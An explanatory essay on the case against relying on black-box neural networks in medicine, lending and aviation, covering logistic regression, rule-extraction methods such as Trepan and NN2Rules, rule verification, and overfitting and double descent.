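# Why black-box neural predictions are hard to adopt in high-risk domains

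## The argument against neural predictions and the terms it uses

An artificial neural network is a statistical model that turns inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, into a prediction by passing them through layers of weighted sums. A training program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the known outcomes of past cases. Doctors, lenders and engineers can use such networks to predict deaths, loan defaults or equipment failures. In high-risk domains, where a wrong prediction can deprive someone of life, liberty, health or livelihood, many practitioners have resisted them for decades. They usually complain that a network is a black box, a model whose path from inputs to prediction a person cannot follow because the model is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. This complaint combines several objections, not all of which concern readability.

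Predicting which pneumonia patients will survive can help a doctor decide who can safely go home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 hospital patients to build eight models for this prediction. One was a regression with nine variables and ten adjustable numbers, small enough that they began converting it into a paper form with about ten lines of points to add up. Another was a neural network with 63 inputs and approximately 600 weights. They compared the models by the percentage of predicted survivors who died, and all eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Among the 30% or so of patients rated safest by each model, fewer than 1.5% died.

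A doctor using the paper score can see which findings count and how much, redo the sum, and object to a line that makes no medical sense. The network takes the patient's values and returns only a number. Cooper and colleagues thought neural networks were popular because they are an effective black-box procedure. They also called this a weakness, because it is hard to inspect a trained network to see what it has learned or to add medical knowledge missing from the data.

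*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why researchers chose logistic regression for use on pneumonia patients, although neural networks ranked the patients by risk more accurately. A rule-learning program in the same project had produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma run a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But it would have been dangerous to use the rule to decide whom to send home. The regression contained the same error, which the researchers could correct by changing one weight. They also knew several ways to correct it in the networks, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns, perhaps one about pregnant women, that nobody would find. On one dataset,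 the networks' AUC (the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor) was 0.86, against 0.77 for regression. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02.

### Logistic regression and the one-hidden-layer network

Logistic regression is the standard model behind many medical risk scores. It multiplies each input x by a coefficient β, adds up the results, and squeezes the sum into a probability p between 0 and 1:

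p = σ(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The coefficients can be interpreted directly. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of the outcome change when its input rises by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed. *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence* (Giacobbe, Marelli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Giannella score, which estimates the risk of bloodstream infection in patients who carry a drug-resistant strain of the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. Chemotherapy or radiation has an odds ratio of 3.07, and each additional body site that carries the bacterium has an odds ratio of 3.37. A patient with chemotherapy and one additional site therefore has about 10.3 times the odds of an otherwise identical patient with neither. Rounding such coefficients to whole numbers is a common way to make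 a point score.

A neural network with one hidden layer repeats the same operation twice. It first computes m intermediate values h₁ to hₘ, known as hidden units, each from its own weighted sum of all the inputs. It then computes the prediction from the hidden units:

hⱼ = σ(aⱼ + wⱼ₁x₁ + … + wⱼₙxₙ), for j = 1, …, m

p = σ(b + v₁h₁ + … + vₘhₘ)

Giacobbe and colleagues point out that without its hidden layer, the model would be logistic regression. The hidden layer lets the model represent curved relationships and interactions between inputs that nobody specified in advance.

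Unlike a coefficient in logistic regression, a weight in the network has no fixed interpretation. In logistic regression, one more unit of xᵢ always adds βᵢ to the log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). In the network, the effect of a small change in xᵢ on the log-odds is the sum, over all hidden units, of vⱼhⱼ(1 − hⱼ)wⱼᵢ. Every hⱼ depends on every input, so the effect of a high heart rate may differ from one patient to the next and can't be read from any single weight.

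The number of weights also grows quickly with the size of the network. A network with n inputs, m hidden units and one output has m(n + 1) + m + 1 weights. In *Prediction models for retinopathy of prematurity occurrence based on artificial neural network*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a network with 12 inputs and 25 hidden units, and therefore 351 weights, to predict an eye disease of premature infants. They trained it on 500 infants. A logistic regression on the same inputs would need 13 coefficients.

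### Fitting and testing a model

The coefficients of a regression and the weights of a network are both parameters, the numbers that fitting adjusts. One measure of how well parameters suit the data is the likelihood, the probability a model gives to the observed data, seen as a function of the model's parameters. Suppose a model gives one patient a 20% risk of death and another a 10% risk, and the first dies while the second survives. If the outcomes are independent, the likelihood is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameters that maximise this product over all patients. Statisticians usually fit logistic regression this way. Network builders may do the same, but many have instead minimised the squared difference between output and outcome. Cooper and colleagues described a network simply as a least-squares curve-fitting procedure.

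A model with many parameters can overfit, meaning that it fits accidents of the training data and performs worse on new data as a result. To guard against this, researchers divide their cases into three sets. They use the training data to adjust the parameters, and the validation data to make choices about the model, such as how many hidden units to include or when to stop training. They use the test data only to measure the finished model's performance. These names vary between papers. Ahmed (2005), in *Artificial neural networks for diagnosis and survival prediction in colon cancer*, accepts "testing set" as a name for the validation data and calls the test data the "verification set".

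Tu, Weinstein and McNeil (1998), in *Predicting mortality after coronary artery bypass surgery*, checked a neural network against fresh data during training and stopped training early so that it would generalize to other patients. On test patients from 1993, the network reached an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.77 for a simple regression.

When cases are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts, train the model on nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat until they have tested on each part once. The average of the ten results estimates how well a model built this way would do on new cases from the same source.

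### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the case against relying on neural networks in high-risk fields runs as follows.

1. A person cannot condense a trained network into simple decision rules.
2. A network overfits, most of all when it learns from small datasets.
3. The set-up of a network is not probabilistic, so the uncertainty of its predictions stays hidden.
4. No accepted criterion determines which inputs and what size of network the data support.

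Therefore, practitioners in high-risk fields cannot responsibly rely on neural networks.

Premise 1 concerns the reasons behind a prediction, and it would hold even if the network were never wrong. Premise 2 would matter even to someone who wanted only correct answers, not reasons. Premise 4 is partly a criticism of the builder. If two competent teams can build different networks from the same data, and there is no agreed way to settle which is better, a doctor has little reason to trust either.

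The conclusion does not follow from the four premises as stated, because they describe networks and the conclusion is about what people ought to do. The argument also needs a premise like "in a high-risk field, nobody should act on a prediction unless they can check the reasons for it, or at least know how far to trust it." A critic could accept the original four premises and still reject this one, on the ground that good results on new patients are enough.

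### How practitioners have put it

Nearly all of this appears in one table in a review by Ayer, Chen and Burnside (2013), *Artificial Neural Networks in Mammography Interpretation and Diagnostic Decision Making*. The disadvantages they list include parameters that are difficult to interpret clinically, a tendency to overfit, and the difficulty of obtaining confidence intervals for the predicted risks. They add that model development is empirical, with few guidelines for choosing the best network structure or training algorithm. The table's one other entry, which the four premises leave out, is that a network is hard to share with other researchers because everything it has learned is stored in a large matrix of weights. The table does not mention the choice of inputs.

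Wu and colleagues go further on premise 3, listing among the limitations of networks that it is "impossible to give a probability of a predicted outcome". Ayer and colleagues say a network's output is often a probability, and object only that it lacks an interval around it. These are different complaints. If a network reports a 30% risk of cancer, one may ask whether 30% of such patients have cancer, which is a question of calibration, or how much the figure would differ if the researchers had trained the network on another sample of patients. Premise 3 covers both questions, and its defenders do not always separate them.

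The eye-disease study also illustrates premise 4. For their logistic regression, Wu and colleagues selected variables with Akaike's information criterion, a score that weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters. For the network, they tried different numbers of hidden units until they obtained the best sensitivity and specificity. In 2005, Ahmed had already called trial and error the most popular approach, and repeated a rule of thumb of about three training cases per weight. By that rule, 500 infants would support a network of about 167 weights, less than half as many as Wu and colleagues used. The practice has not changed much since. *Multi-cohort transcriptomics integration for building and validating a diagnostic model* (2026), a study of septic shock, uses a network with five inputs and five hidden units. The stated reason for the small size is to limit overfitting, and most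 of the other settings are the software's defaults.

Recent reviews largely repeat the older objections. Li and Liu (2026), in *Machine learning-driven cancer diagnostics with improved robustness and interpretability*, warn that networks overfit easily in studies that measure many molecular features in few patients. They also find that results can vary with the random starting weights and that the lack of transparency can undermine clinicians' trust. They compare five methods and give neural networks one star out of five for interpretability. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* (2026), a review of prediction from numerical features of medical scans, treats opacity and missing uncertainty estimates as a single obstacle, because they leave clinicians unable to tell readily whether to trust or challenge a prediction.

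Ahmed argued that neural networks should not count as black boxes, because mathematicians have proved that a network with suitable weights can approximate any nonlinear function. But that theorem is about what networks can represent, and it doesn't help a doctor interpret the weights of a particular network.

### Slow adoption, and whether it is justified

Statements of the argument tend to conflate a descriptive claim, that these features of networks slow their adoption, with a normative claim, that they should slow it. Evidence for one does not establish the other, since doctors might avoid a sound tool out of habit or adopt a bad one because it is convenient.

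The descriptive claim is common in the medical literature. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that only an estimated 5% of published models reach prospective studies, which follow new patients forward in time, and attributes this to mistrust of black boxes. The figure alone doesn't show that mistrust is the cause, since a model may also stall because it predicts poorly or because nobody pays for a trial.

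The normative claim comes in milder and stricter forms. Giacobbe and colleagues hold that a simple, interpretable model is preferable when it matches a black box in accuracy. Few would disagree, and such ties do occur. *Association of white matter hyperintensity with systemic inflammation markers and cognitive assessments* (2025), a study of changes visible on brain scans, reports AUCs of 0.813 for a network and 0.814 for a logistic regression, and favours the regression because it is easier to interpret and apply. The pneumonia researchers followed a much stricter principle, giving up accuracy to keep a model they could read. That principle can sacrifice a lot of accuracy. On Wu and colleagues' test set of 91 infants, an existing point score reached an AUC of 0.557, barely better than chance, while their two networks reached 0.857 and 0.908.

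Some researchers reject the normative claim, at least for routine work. *Neural network model outperforms conventional equations in LDL cholesterol estimation* (2025) presents a network that estimates one blood value from three others, and calls full transparency unnecessary for everyday clinical use. A more general objection is that experienced doctors cannot fully describe their own reasoning either, so predictions should be judged by whether they are correct, useful, safe and properly validated. Giacobbe and colleagues report this objection but find it incomplete. They argue that explanations support a patient's right to share in decisions, and that a strange-looking risk factor can alert researchers to a bias in the data, as the asthma rule did, or to a plain error. Yet they concede that some useful predictions may never have an explanation that makes sense to a clinician. One network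 they discuss detected some signal of fungal bloodstream infection from platelet counts and other nonspecific laboratory results, which Giacobbe and colleagues could not do unaided.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

People who ask for an explanation of a prediction may want an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation. An interpretable model is one that a person can read and check directly, such as a short rule list or a point score. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after training, that describes the model's behaviour. Two widely used post-hoc methods, SHAP and LIME, assign each input a share of the credit for a particular prediction.

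In the asthma case, the logistic regression's weight on asthma is part of the calculation, so a person who reads it knows exactly what the model does with that fact and can change the predictions by changing the weight. A post-hoc method applied to the network might also have flagged asthma as lowering the risk, but its output would have been a separate calculation about the network, which could be wrong without affecting the network's predictions. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* (2026) describes such explanations as approximations that may be unstable or misleading without careful validation. According to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* (2026), they may raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged.

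Rules extracted from a trained network can be an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation, depending on how they are used. Ayer and colleagues describe a network by Tourassi and co-workers that let users extract decision rules about breast lesions, with an AUC of 0.84, comparable to that of an ordinary network. If a hospital makes its predictions with the extracted rules, it has an interpretable model that it can test like any other. If the network still makes the predictions, the rules only explain them, and their value depends on their fidelity, the share of inputs on which they agree with the network.

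## Turning a trained network into decision rules

Researchers have written programs that turn trained networks into if-then rules since at least 1988, so premise 1 is false if it means that nobody can do this. But the rules are only good if a person can read them and they agree with the network in the cases that matter.

Programs that turn a trained network into rules fall into two families. Decompositional methods write rules for each hidden unit. Pedagogical methods ignore the network's internals, run many inputs through it and learn rules from the outputs. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) reviewed 14 programs, two of which mix these approaches. Only one of the 14, DeepRED, was meant for networks with more than two hidden layers.

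### Reading rules off the hidden units

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, explains decompositional methods with a single unit that has five yes/no inputs, x₁ to x₅, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. The unit switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 9. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all true, they add up to 14, and the sum is still 10 if x₅ is also true, so the unit is on whatever the other two inputs are. The unit also switches on when x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false, and when x₁ and x₃ are true and x₅ is false. These three rules describe the unit exactly, and removing any condition from a rule would make that rule wrong.

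For a network with a hidden layer, the program writes such rules for every hidden unit, then writes rules for the output in terms of the hidden units, and combines the two sets. The search can be very large. With n yes/no inputs there are 3ⁿ possible rules of this form, because a rule can require each input to be true, require it to be false or leave it out. Twenty inputs give about 3.5 billion rules. Early programs reduced the search by limiting the number of conditions in a rule, or by considering only combinations that occurred in the training data.

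Rule extraction also has problems that a faster computer would not solve. Most of these methods treat a hidden unit as a switch, but the smooth units described earlier often take values between 0 and 1, and rounding those values changes the predictions. Networks also tend to spread one medically meaningful feature over many hidden units, so the rules for a single unit may not describe anything a doctor would recognise. Because every hidden unit gets its own rules, a larger network produces a longer rule set even when it computes nothing more complicated than a smaller one.

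### Trepan: the network as an oracle

Craven wrote a pedagogical program, Trepan, that avoids these problems by ignoring the weights. It uses the network as an oracle, a source that will classify as many inputs as the program submits. It then uses these classifications to build a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a predicted class. Because Trepan needs only inputs and outputs, it works on any black box.

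1. It runs the training cases through the network and replaces their true outcomes with the network's answers. From then on it treats those answers as correct, including the wrong ones.
2. It estimates how the inputs are distributed and generates artificial cases that resemble the real ones. An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data as its tests divide the cases into ever smaller groups. Trepan tops up each group, to at least 10,000 cases in Craven's classification experiments.
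3. It picks the single test that best separates the classes, then tries to extend it to an "m-of-n" test, which a case passes if it meets at least m of n conditions. "At least two of: chest pain, high cholesterol, age over 60" would be such a test. A statistical check blocks extensions that hardly change how the cases divide.
4. For each outcome of the test it creates a new branch, generates cases that satisfy every test on the way there, and runs them through the network.
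5. It next extends the branch where the tree has most to gain. The score is the share of all cases that reach the branch, multiplied by the share of those on which tree and network disagree. A branch with 30% of the cases and 20% disagreement scores 0.06, and goes ahead of one with 5% of the cases and 60% disagreement, which scores 0.03.
6. It closes a branch once it is statistically confident that almost all cases there belong to one class. It stops altogether when the tree reaches a size set by the user, which was 31 tests in these experiments. Of all the trees it built along the way, it returns the one that agrees best with the network on held-back cases, after merging branches that lead to the same answer.

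The size limit reflects Craven's belief that, for many problems, no concise description matches a network perfectly. Trepan therefore places its limited number of tests where real cases are most likely to fall.

Craven tested Trepan on six classification problems. The table gives averages over repeated splits of the data. "Direct tree" is a tree that C4.5, a standard tree-learning program, built from the original data without using a network.

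| Problem | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Direct tree accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Tests in Trepan tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 94.1% | 9.0 |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 96.0% | 10.7 |
| Stress in English words | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% | 91.0% | 26.2 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 11.7 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 89.3% | 9.5 |
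| Party of US representatives | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 11.5 |

These are good results. In heart disease, a tree of about eleven tests kept most of the network's advantage over the direct tree. But the gains over direct trees are probably larger than usual, because Craven deliberately chose problems on which networks beat trees. Some trees are also more complex than their number of tests suggests. The promoter trees had about 12 tests on average, but because m-of-n tests can be long, those tests contained 105 references to inputs, compared with seven in the direct trees.

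Trepan did worse on a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The tree's first test brought it to nearly 80% agreement with the network on whether the rate would rise or fall, and further tests barely improved it. Yet over 216 days of test data, a trader following the tree would have made almost the same profit as one following the network. Craven attributes this to many of the network's predictions being close to zero, where a tiny difference changes the predicted direction. Fidelity gives such a disagreement the same weight as a disastrous one, which made this tree look worse than it was and can just as easily make a rule set look better than it is.

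### Five rules for refusing a loan

Short rules are useful to lenders, who may have to tell an applicant why they refused a loan. *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation* (Baesens, Setiono and colleagues, 2003) extracted rules from networks trained on credit data. A follow-up, *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams* (Mues, Huysmans and colleagues, 2004), gives one rule set in full. The data came from a large Benelux bank and covered 3,123 cases with 33 inputs. The set has five rules for identifying bad applicants, which use seven of the inputs, and it classes everyone else as good. Mues and colleagues describe its accuracy on independent test data as very high.

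A reader can learn a lot from these rules in a few minutes. All five apply only to applicants with savings of at most €12.40, so they never refuse anyone with more. Two refuse an applicant only if income is *above* €719. If a new client with no property and almost no savings wants a cash loan for a year or less, the rules accept the application on a low income and refuse it on a higher one, unless the client works in one particular economic sector. Perhaps the bank had already screened low-income applicants more strictly, which would make this another case like the asthma rule. It may also be an accident of the data. Either way, a loan officer can spot the rule and question it.

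Mues and colleagues also redrew the rules in forms that are easier to use and check. A decision table that listed every relevant combination of conditions had 192 columns, and they reduced it to 14 without changing any decision. The table makes it easy to see that every applicant gets exactly one decision. They then drew a decision diagram, which is like a decision tree except that branches can rejoin when the remaining tests are the same. It needed 9 tests, compared with 12 for the tree.

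### A small network worked out by hand

Exact extraction is easiest to follow in networks whose hidden units use the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which most modern networks use instead of σ. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), where z is its weighted sum. The unit is on when z is positive and outputs z; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear formula up to its final yes/no decision.

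Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

It raises an alarm when h₁ − h₂ exceeds 0.2. We can find the exact rules by going through the on/off patterns.

| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs with this pattern | h₁ − h₂ | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | if x₁ + x₂ > 1.2 |
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | 2x₂ − 1 | if x₂ > 0.6 |
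| off | on or off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 or less | never |

The network raises an alarm if x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1.2, or if x₁ > x₂ and x₂ > 0.6. These two rules have 100% fidelity.

A person might prefer the simpler rule "both inputs above 0.6". If inputs are spread uniformly over the square, the network raises an alarm on 24% of them and the simple rule on 16%. Every alarm from the simple rule is also an alarm from the network, so they disagree on 8% of inputs and the fidelity is 92%. But the simple rule misses a third of the network's alarms. At x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.9, for instance, the network raises an alarm and the rule does not. When alarms are rare, very poor rules can have high fidelity. A rule that never raises an alarm would have 76% fidelity here.

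Adding a second rule of the same kind, "x₁ above 0.4 and x₂ above 0.8", raises fidelity to 96%. But the boundary x₁ + x₂ = 1.2 slopes, and rules that test one input at a time can only approximate it in steps. With k evenly spaced steps, the rules miss 8%/k of the inputs, so 99.9% fidelity takes 80 rules. For this reason, *Explanation from Neural Networks* (Corbett-Clark, 1998) calls such rules intrinsically poor at describing the boundaries that networks produce. Rules that can test sums need only two lines, but users must then interpret a condition like "age plus blood pressure above 1.2".

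### NN2Rules and the length of exact rule lists

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) automates this kind of exact extraction for ReLU networks. It requires inputs with a fixed set of possible values, so a continuous quantity such as age must first be divided into bins. For each unit in the first hidden layer, it finds the combinations of input values that guarantee the unit is on or off, and stores the linear formula that applies in each case. For a unit in the next layer, it combines the conditions of the incoming units, adds up their formulas with the appropriate weights, and finds where the result is positive. When it reaches the output, it has a list of rules that gives the network's answer for every possible input.

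The rule lists can be extremely long. One test network predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It had nine inputs and only nine hidden units, six in one layer and three in the next. NN2Rules needed 12,802 rules to describe when the network predicts an income above that threshold. This is about seven times the number of different cases above the threshold in the training data (1,793), though Lal and Mithal point out that it is a small fraction of the 108,864 possible input combinations. NN2Rules produced 2,064, 280 and 182 rules for networks of the same size trained on other problems. Some of the length comes from the program, which always tests the inputs in a fixed order and so splits some broad rules into several narrow ones.

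Lal and Mithal then kept only the rules that applied to at least one training case. On the census data, this removed more than nine-tenths of the rules and lowered fidelity by less than one percentage point. The remaining 553 rules had 99.2% fidelity, compared with 94.9% for a tree from a simplified version of Trepan. But few people could keep 553 rules in mind, and the network was not much more accurate than simpler models, at 85.4% against 84.3% for a tree learned directly from the data.

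The shortened lists also matched the network least reliably on the cases it got wrong, which is where an auditor would most want them to match. On a dataset about admission to nursery schools, the shortened list agreed with the network on 98.5% of test cases, but on only 53% of the cases that the network got wrong. On a dataset about whether cars were acceptable to buyers, the shortened list matched 54% of the network's errors, and Trepan matched 38.5%. These networks made few errors, so the percentages rest on few cases. But low agreement on errors is what one would expect, since both methods rely on the training data, and networks tend to err where those data are a poor guide.

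Exact lists grow because each on/off pattern has its own linear formula and may need its own rule. With m hidden units there are 2ᵐ conceivable patterns. Not all of them can occur when there are few inputs. In a network with n inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches along a flat boundary, and m such boundaries cut the input space into at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

pieces, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of m. For two inputs and two units this gives four. For 12 inputs and 25 units, the size of Wu and colleagues' eye-disease network, a ReLU network could have up to 16.8 million. This is only an upper limit, and neighbouring patterns often lead to the same answer, as the two patterns with h₁ off did above. But adding units usually adds pieces, and deeper networks can create more of them with the same number of units.

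Rule sets can be much shorter if they don't need perfect fidelity, and how short depends a lot on what the rules may refer to. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) describes a method for networks that classify items, such as scientific papers, using the links between them. On one collection of papers, it reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while an older method needed 318 rules for 78.6%. On another, it reached 99.9% with 31 rules. However, these networks have no nonlinear hidden units, so they lack the on/off patterns that make exact lists grow.

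*J-Miner* (2026) applies rule extraction to language models that have learned to classify texts. Rules with 16 variables agreed with the models on at least 90% of test cases for spam, formality and toxicity, while film reviews needed 32 variables to reach that level. But the variables are readings from the model's internal layers, so a layperson may not be able to follow even a short rule. In *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), the rules extracted from the best network were 94% accurate, compared with 96.3% for the network itself and 84.4% for a directly learned decision tree.

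*NeuroRule* (2026) presents its results as a challenge to the usual trade-off between performance and explainability. The trade-off between fidelity and rule length is harder to avoid. *ReasonX* (2026) used a tree only three tests deep to imitate another type of black box, a large collection of decision trees, with 92.1% fidelity. It notes that a deeper tree would be more faithful but would produce more complex rules.

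### Checking that a rule is true of the network

All these fidelity figures come from samples. A rule can agree with the network on every sampled case but differ from it on an untested one. In a safety-critical system, an engineer may want proof that the rule matches the network on all inputs.

Some early methods were meant to provide this by tracking the range of values each unit can take. Consider the rule "if both inputs are above 0.6, there is an alarm" in the network with two hidden units. With both inputs between 0.6 and 1, h₁ lies between 0.2 and 1, and h₂ lies between 0 and 0.4. The rule is true, but the method cannot confirm it, because these ranges allow h₁ − h₂ to be as low as −0.2. That value combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which cannot occur together because both units depend on the same inputs. To prove the rule, we have to treat "h₂ off" and "h₂ on" as separate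 cases, and the difference is above 0.2 in both. In a larger network, each unit that needs this treatment can double the number of cases.

Wurm's *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that checking a rule against a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. Roughly, a false rule always has a short refutation that a computer can verify quickly, but a true rule may have no short proof. The refutation only has to list which hidden units are on at some counterexample and which of the rule's conditions that counterexample meets. Once these are fixed, the remaining constraints are linear, so a standard algorithm can quickly confirm that such an input exists. Confirming a rule requires ruling out counterexamples for every possible combination of active units and conditions.

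The "complete" part means that the problem is as hard as any with this property. Wurm shows this by translating logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and a solution is a choice of values that makes every clause true. Wurm builds a ReLU network whose output reaches 1 for some inputs between 0 and 1 if the puzzle has a solution, and stays below 1 for all such inputs if it doesn't. Anyone who could check the rule "the output is always below 1 for such inputs" could therefore tell whether the puzzle is unsolvable. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this quickly for every puzzle, so none can check rules quickly for every network. The same holds for rules like "a higher income never turns an acceptance into a refusal", which a lender might well want to guarantee after seeing the Benelux rules.

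This worst-case result rules out a method that is fast on every network, but networks built from logic puzzles may be much harder to check than those produced by ordinary training. In practice, verification programs can handle some networks with hundreds of hidden units. A rule usually concerns a limited region of inputs, and many units stay on or stay off throughout that region, so the program does not have to split them into cases. The best-known test problem is a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 hidden units and therefore 2³⁰⁰ conceivable on/off patterns. The program Reluplex nevertheless proved safety properties for some of these networks.

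### Collision avoidance: networks, tables and diagrams

The networks imitate ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its advice is either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original system looks up this advice in five tables, one for each possible previous piece of advice. Each table covers nearly 90 million situations, defined by quantities such as distance, angle and speed. The tables are exact but take up 944 MB each, too much for many small aircraft. Engineers therefore trained 45 networks to reproduce them in about 0.5 MB per table.

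Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with their corresponding tables. Where the table said "clear of conflict", four networks matched it in more than 96% of situations and the fifth in 92.3%. Where the table advised a turn, the networks matched it in only 57.4% to 70.0% of situations. Some of these mismatches may be minor, such as a strong left turn in place of a weak one. But like the simple alarm rule, the networks were good at the easy and common answer and much worse at advising turns, which is what matters for safety. One remedy is to keep parts of the original table as a fallback where the network is unreliable, but that raises the size to at least 65 MB.

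Boniol and colleagues instead propose binary decision diagrams, which are like the credit-scoring diagram except that every test is a yes/no question about a single bit. Each diagram takes up between 1.8 and 2.8 MB and gives the same advice as its original table in every situation. On a desktop computer, a diagram took 0.45 microseconds per decision on average, compared with 1.58 for a network. However, the diagrams leave out the tables' scores for each possible manoeuvre, so they cannot yet handle several approaching aircraft at once.

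The diagrams also make it practical to check the tables that the networks are supposed to reproduce. Boniol and colleagues tested ten properties that earlier researchers had used to verify the networks, and four failed on at least one table. Reluplex had proved several of these four for some of the networks. The proofs may still be correct, because they apply to the networks, which differ from the tables. Someone still has to decide whether the table or the property is wrong.

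Nobody could read these diagrams from start to finish. One of them has 483,638 nodes, and the full set runs to about 1.5 million lines as a computer program. An engineer can trust the diagrams because a computer can check them exhaustively, whereas a loan officer can trust nine tests after reading them. The evidence does support a weaker version of premise 1. People can extract rules from a trained network, but they often cannot get rules that are at once short, faithful to the network and feasible to check.

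## Overfitting and the limits of a good test score

Premise 2 is that networks overfit, especially when they learn from small datasets. A model with few parameters cannot fit all the noise in its training data, such as a frail patient who happens to survive, so it fits only the broad pattern. Each added parameter lets it fit the noise more closely. Textbooks therefore draw the error on new data as a U-shaped curve. As the model grows, the error falls while the model learns more of the real pattern, then rises as it fits more of the noise. The error on the training data keeps falling, so it does not show when overfitting begins.

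Linear regression shows how badly a model can overfit. Suppose a researcher has data on 100 patients and fits a regression by least squares, using p inputs that are pure noise (independent, normally distributed numbers unrelated to the outcome). Measured in multiples of the outcome's variance, the average squared error is 1 − p/100 on the training patients and 1 + p/(99 − p) on new ones, for p up to 98. Always predicting the true average outcome would give an error of 1.

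With 100 inputs, the regression can match every training outcome exactly. With more than 100, infinitely many sets of coefficients do so, and the software has to pick one, commonly the set whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. With p inputs, where p is at least 102, the error on new patients under this choice is 1 + 100/(p − 101), which falls as p grows.

| Noise inputs | Error on training patients | Error on new patients |
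|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 11.0 |
| 110 | 0 | 12.1 |
| 200 | 0 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.11 |

With close to 100 inputs, there is hardly any choice of coefficients, and those that fit the noise tend to be huge, which makes predictions for new patients very inaccurate. With 1,000 inputs, many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and some have small values that barely distort the predictions.

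### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) called this shape double descent and found it in neural networks. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 images of handwritten digits. The error on new images peaked at about 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden units, where the networks became able to fit the training images exactly, and fell again in larger networks. In a related model with fixed, random hidden units, the version at this threshold could not classify digits at all, while the largest versions beat the best small ones. Belkin and colleagues attribute the improvement in larger models to the same preference for small coefficients as in the regression above, because a larger model allows smoother exact fits.

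Double descent refutes the simple claim that more parameters always mean more overfitting. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that it also occurs outside neural networks and traces it back three decades before its recent fame. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that the U-shaped curve still holds, but that people have plotted it against the wrong quantity. The paper re-examined earlier experiments on decision trees, boosting and linear regression, and found that the second descent began where the experimenters had changed how they added parameters. With trees, they first grew one tree deeper and then averaged more and more trees. When Curth and colleagues instead measured how many parameters each model effectively used on new cases, the curves were U-shaped again. A raw parameter count is therefore a poor guide to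 overfitting, which is also a problem for criteria like AIC that penalize a model for every parameter.

### Why small clinical datasets are different

In the table above, 1,000 noise inputs did no better than ten. A larger model may overfit less, but it can't supply information missing from the patients' records. Many clinical networks are also too small to reach the second descent. A network with one output needs about as many weights as training cases to fit them exactly. Wu and colleagues' eye-disease network had 351 weights for 500 infants, so it was below this threshold, where the classical warning still applies.

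Wrong labels make overfitting worse. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024), networks got steadily better at telling handwritten 3s from 5s as they got wider when the training labels were left unchanged, but the error peak appeared after the experimenters added 20% label noise. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) notes that the peak grows with the share of wrong labels. Medical labels often contain errors, because researchers take diagnoses from billing codes or from programs that search doctors' reports.

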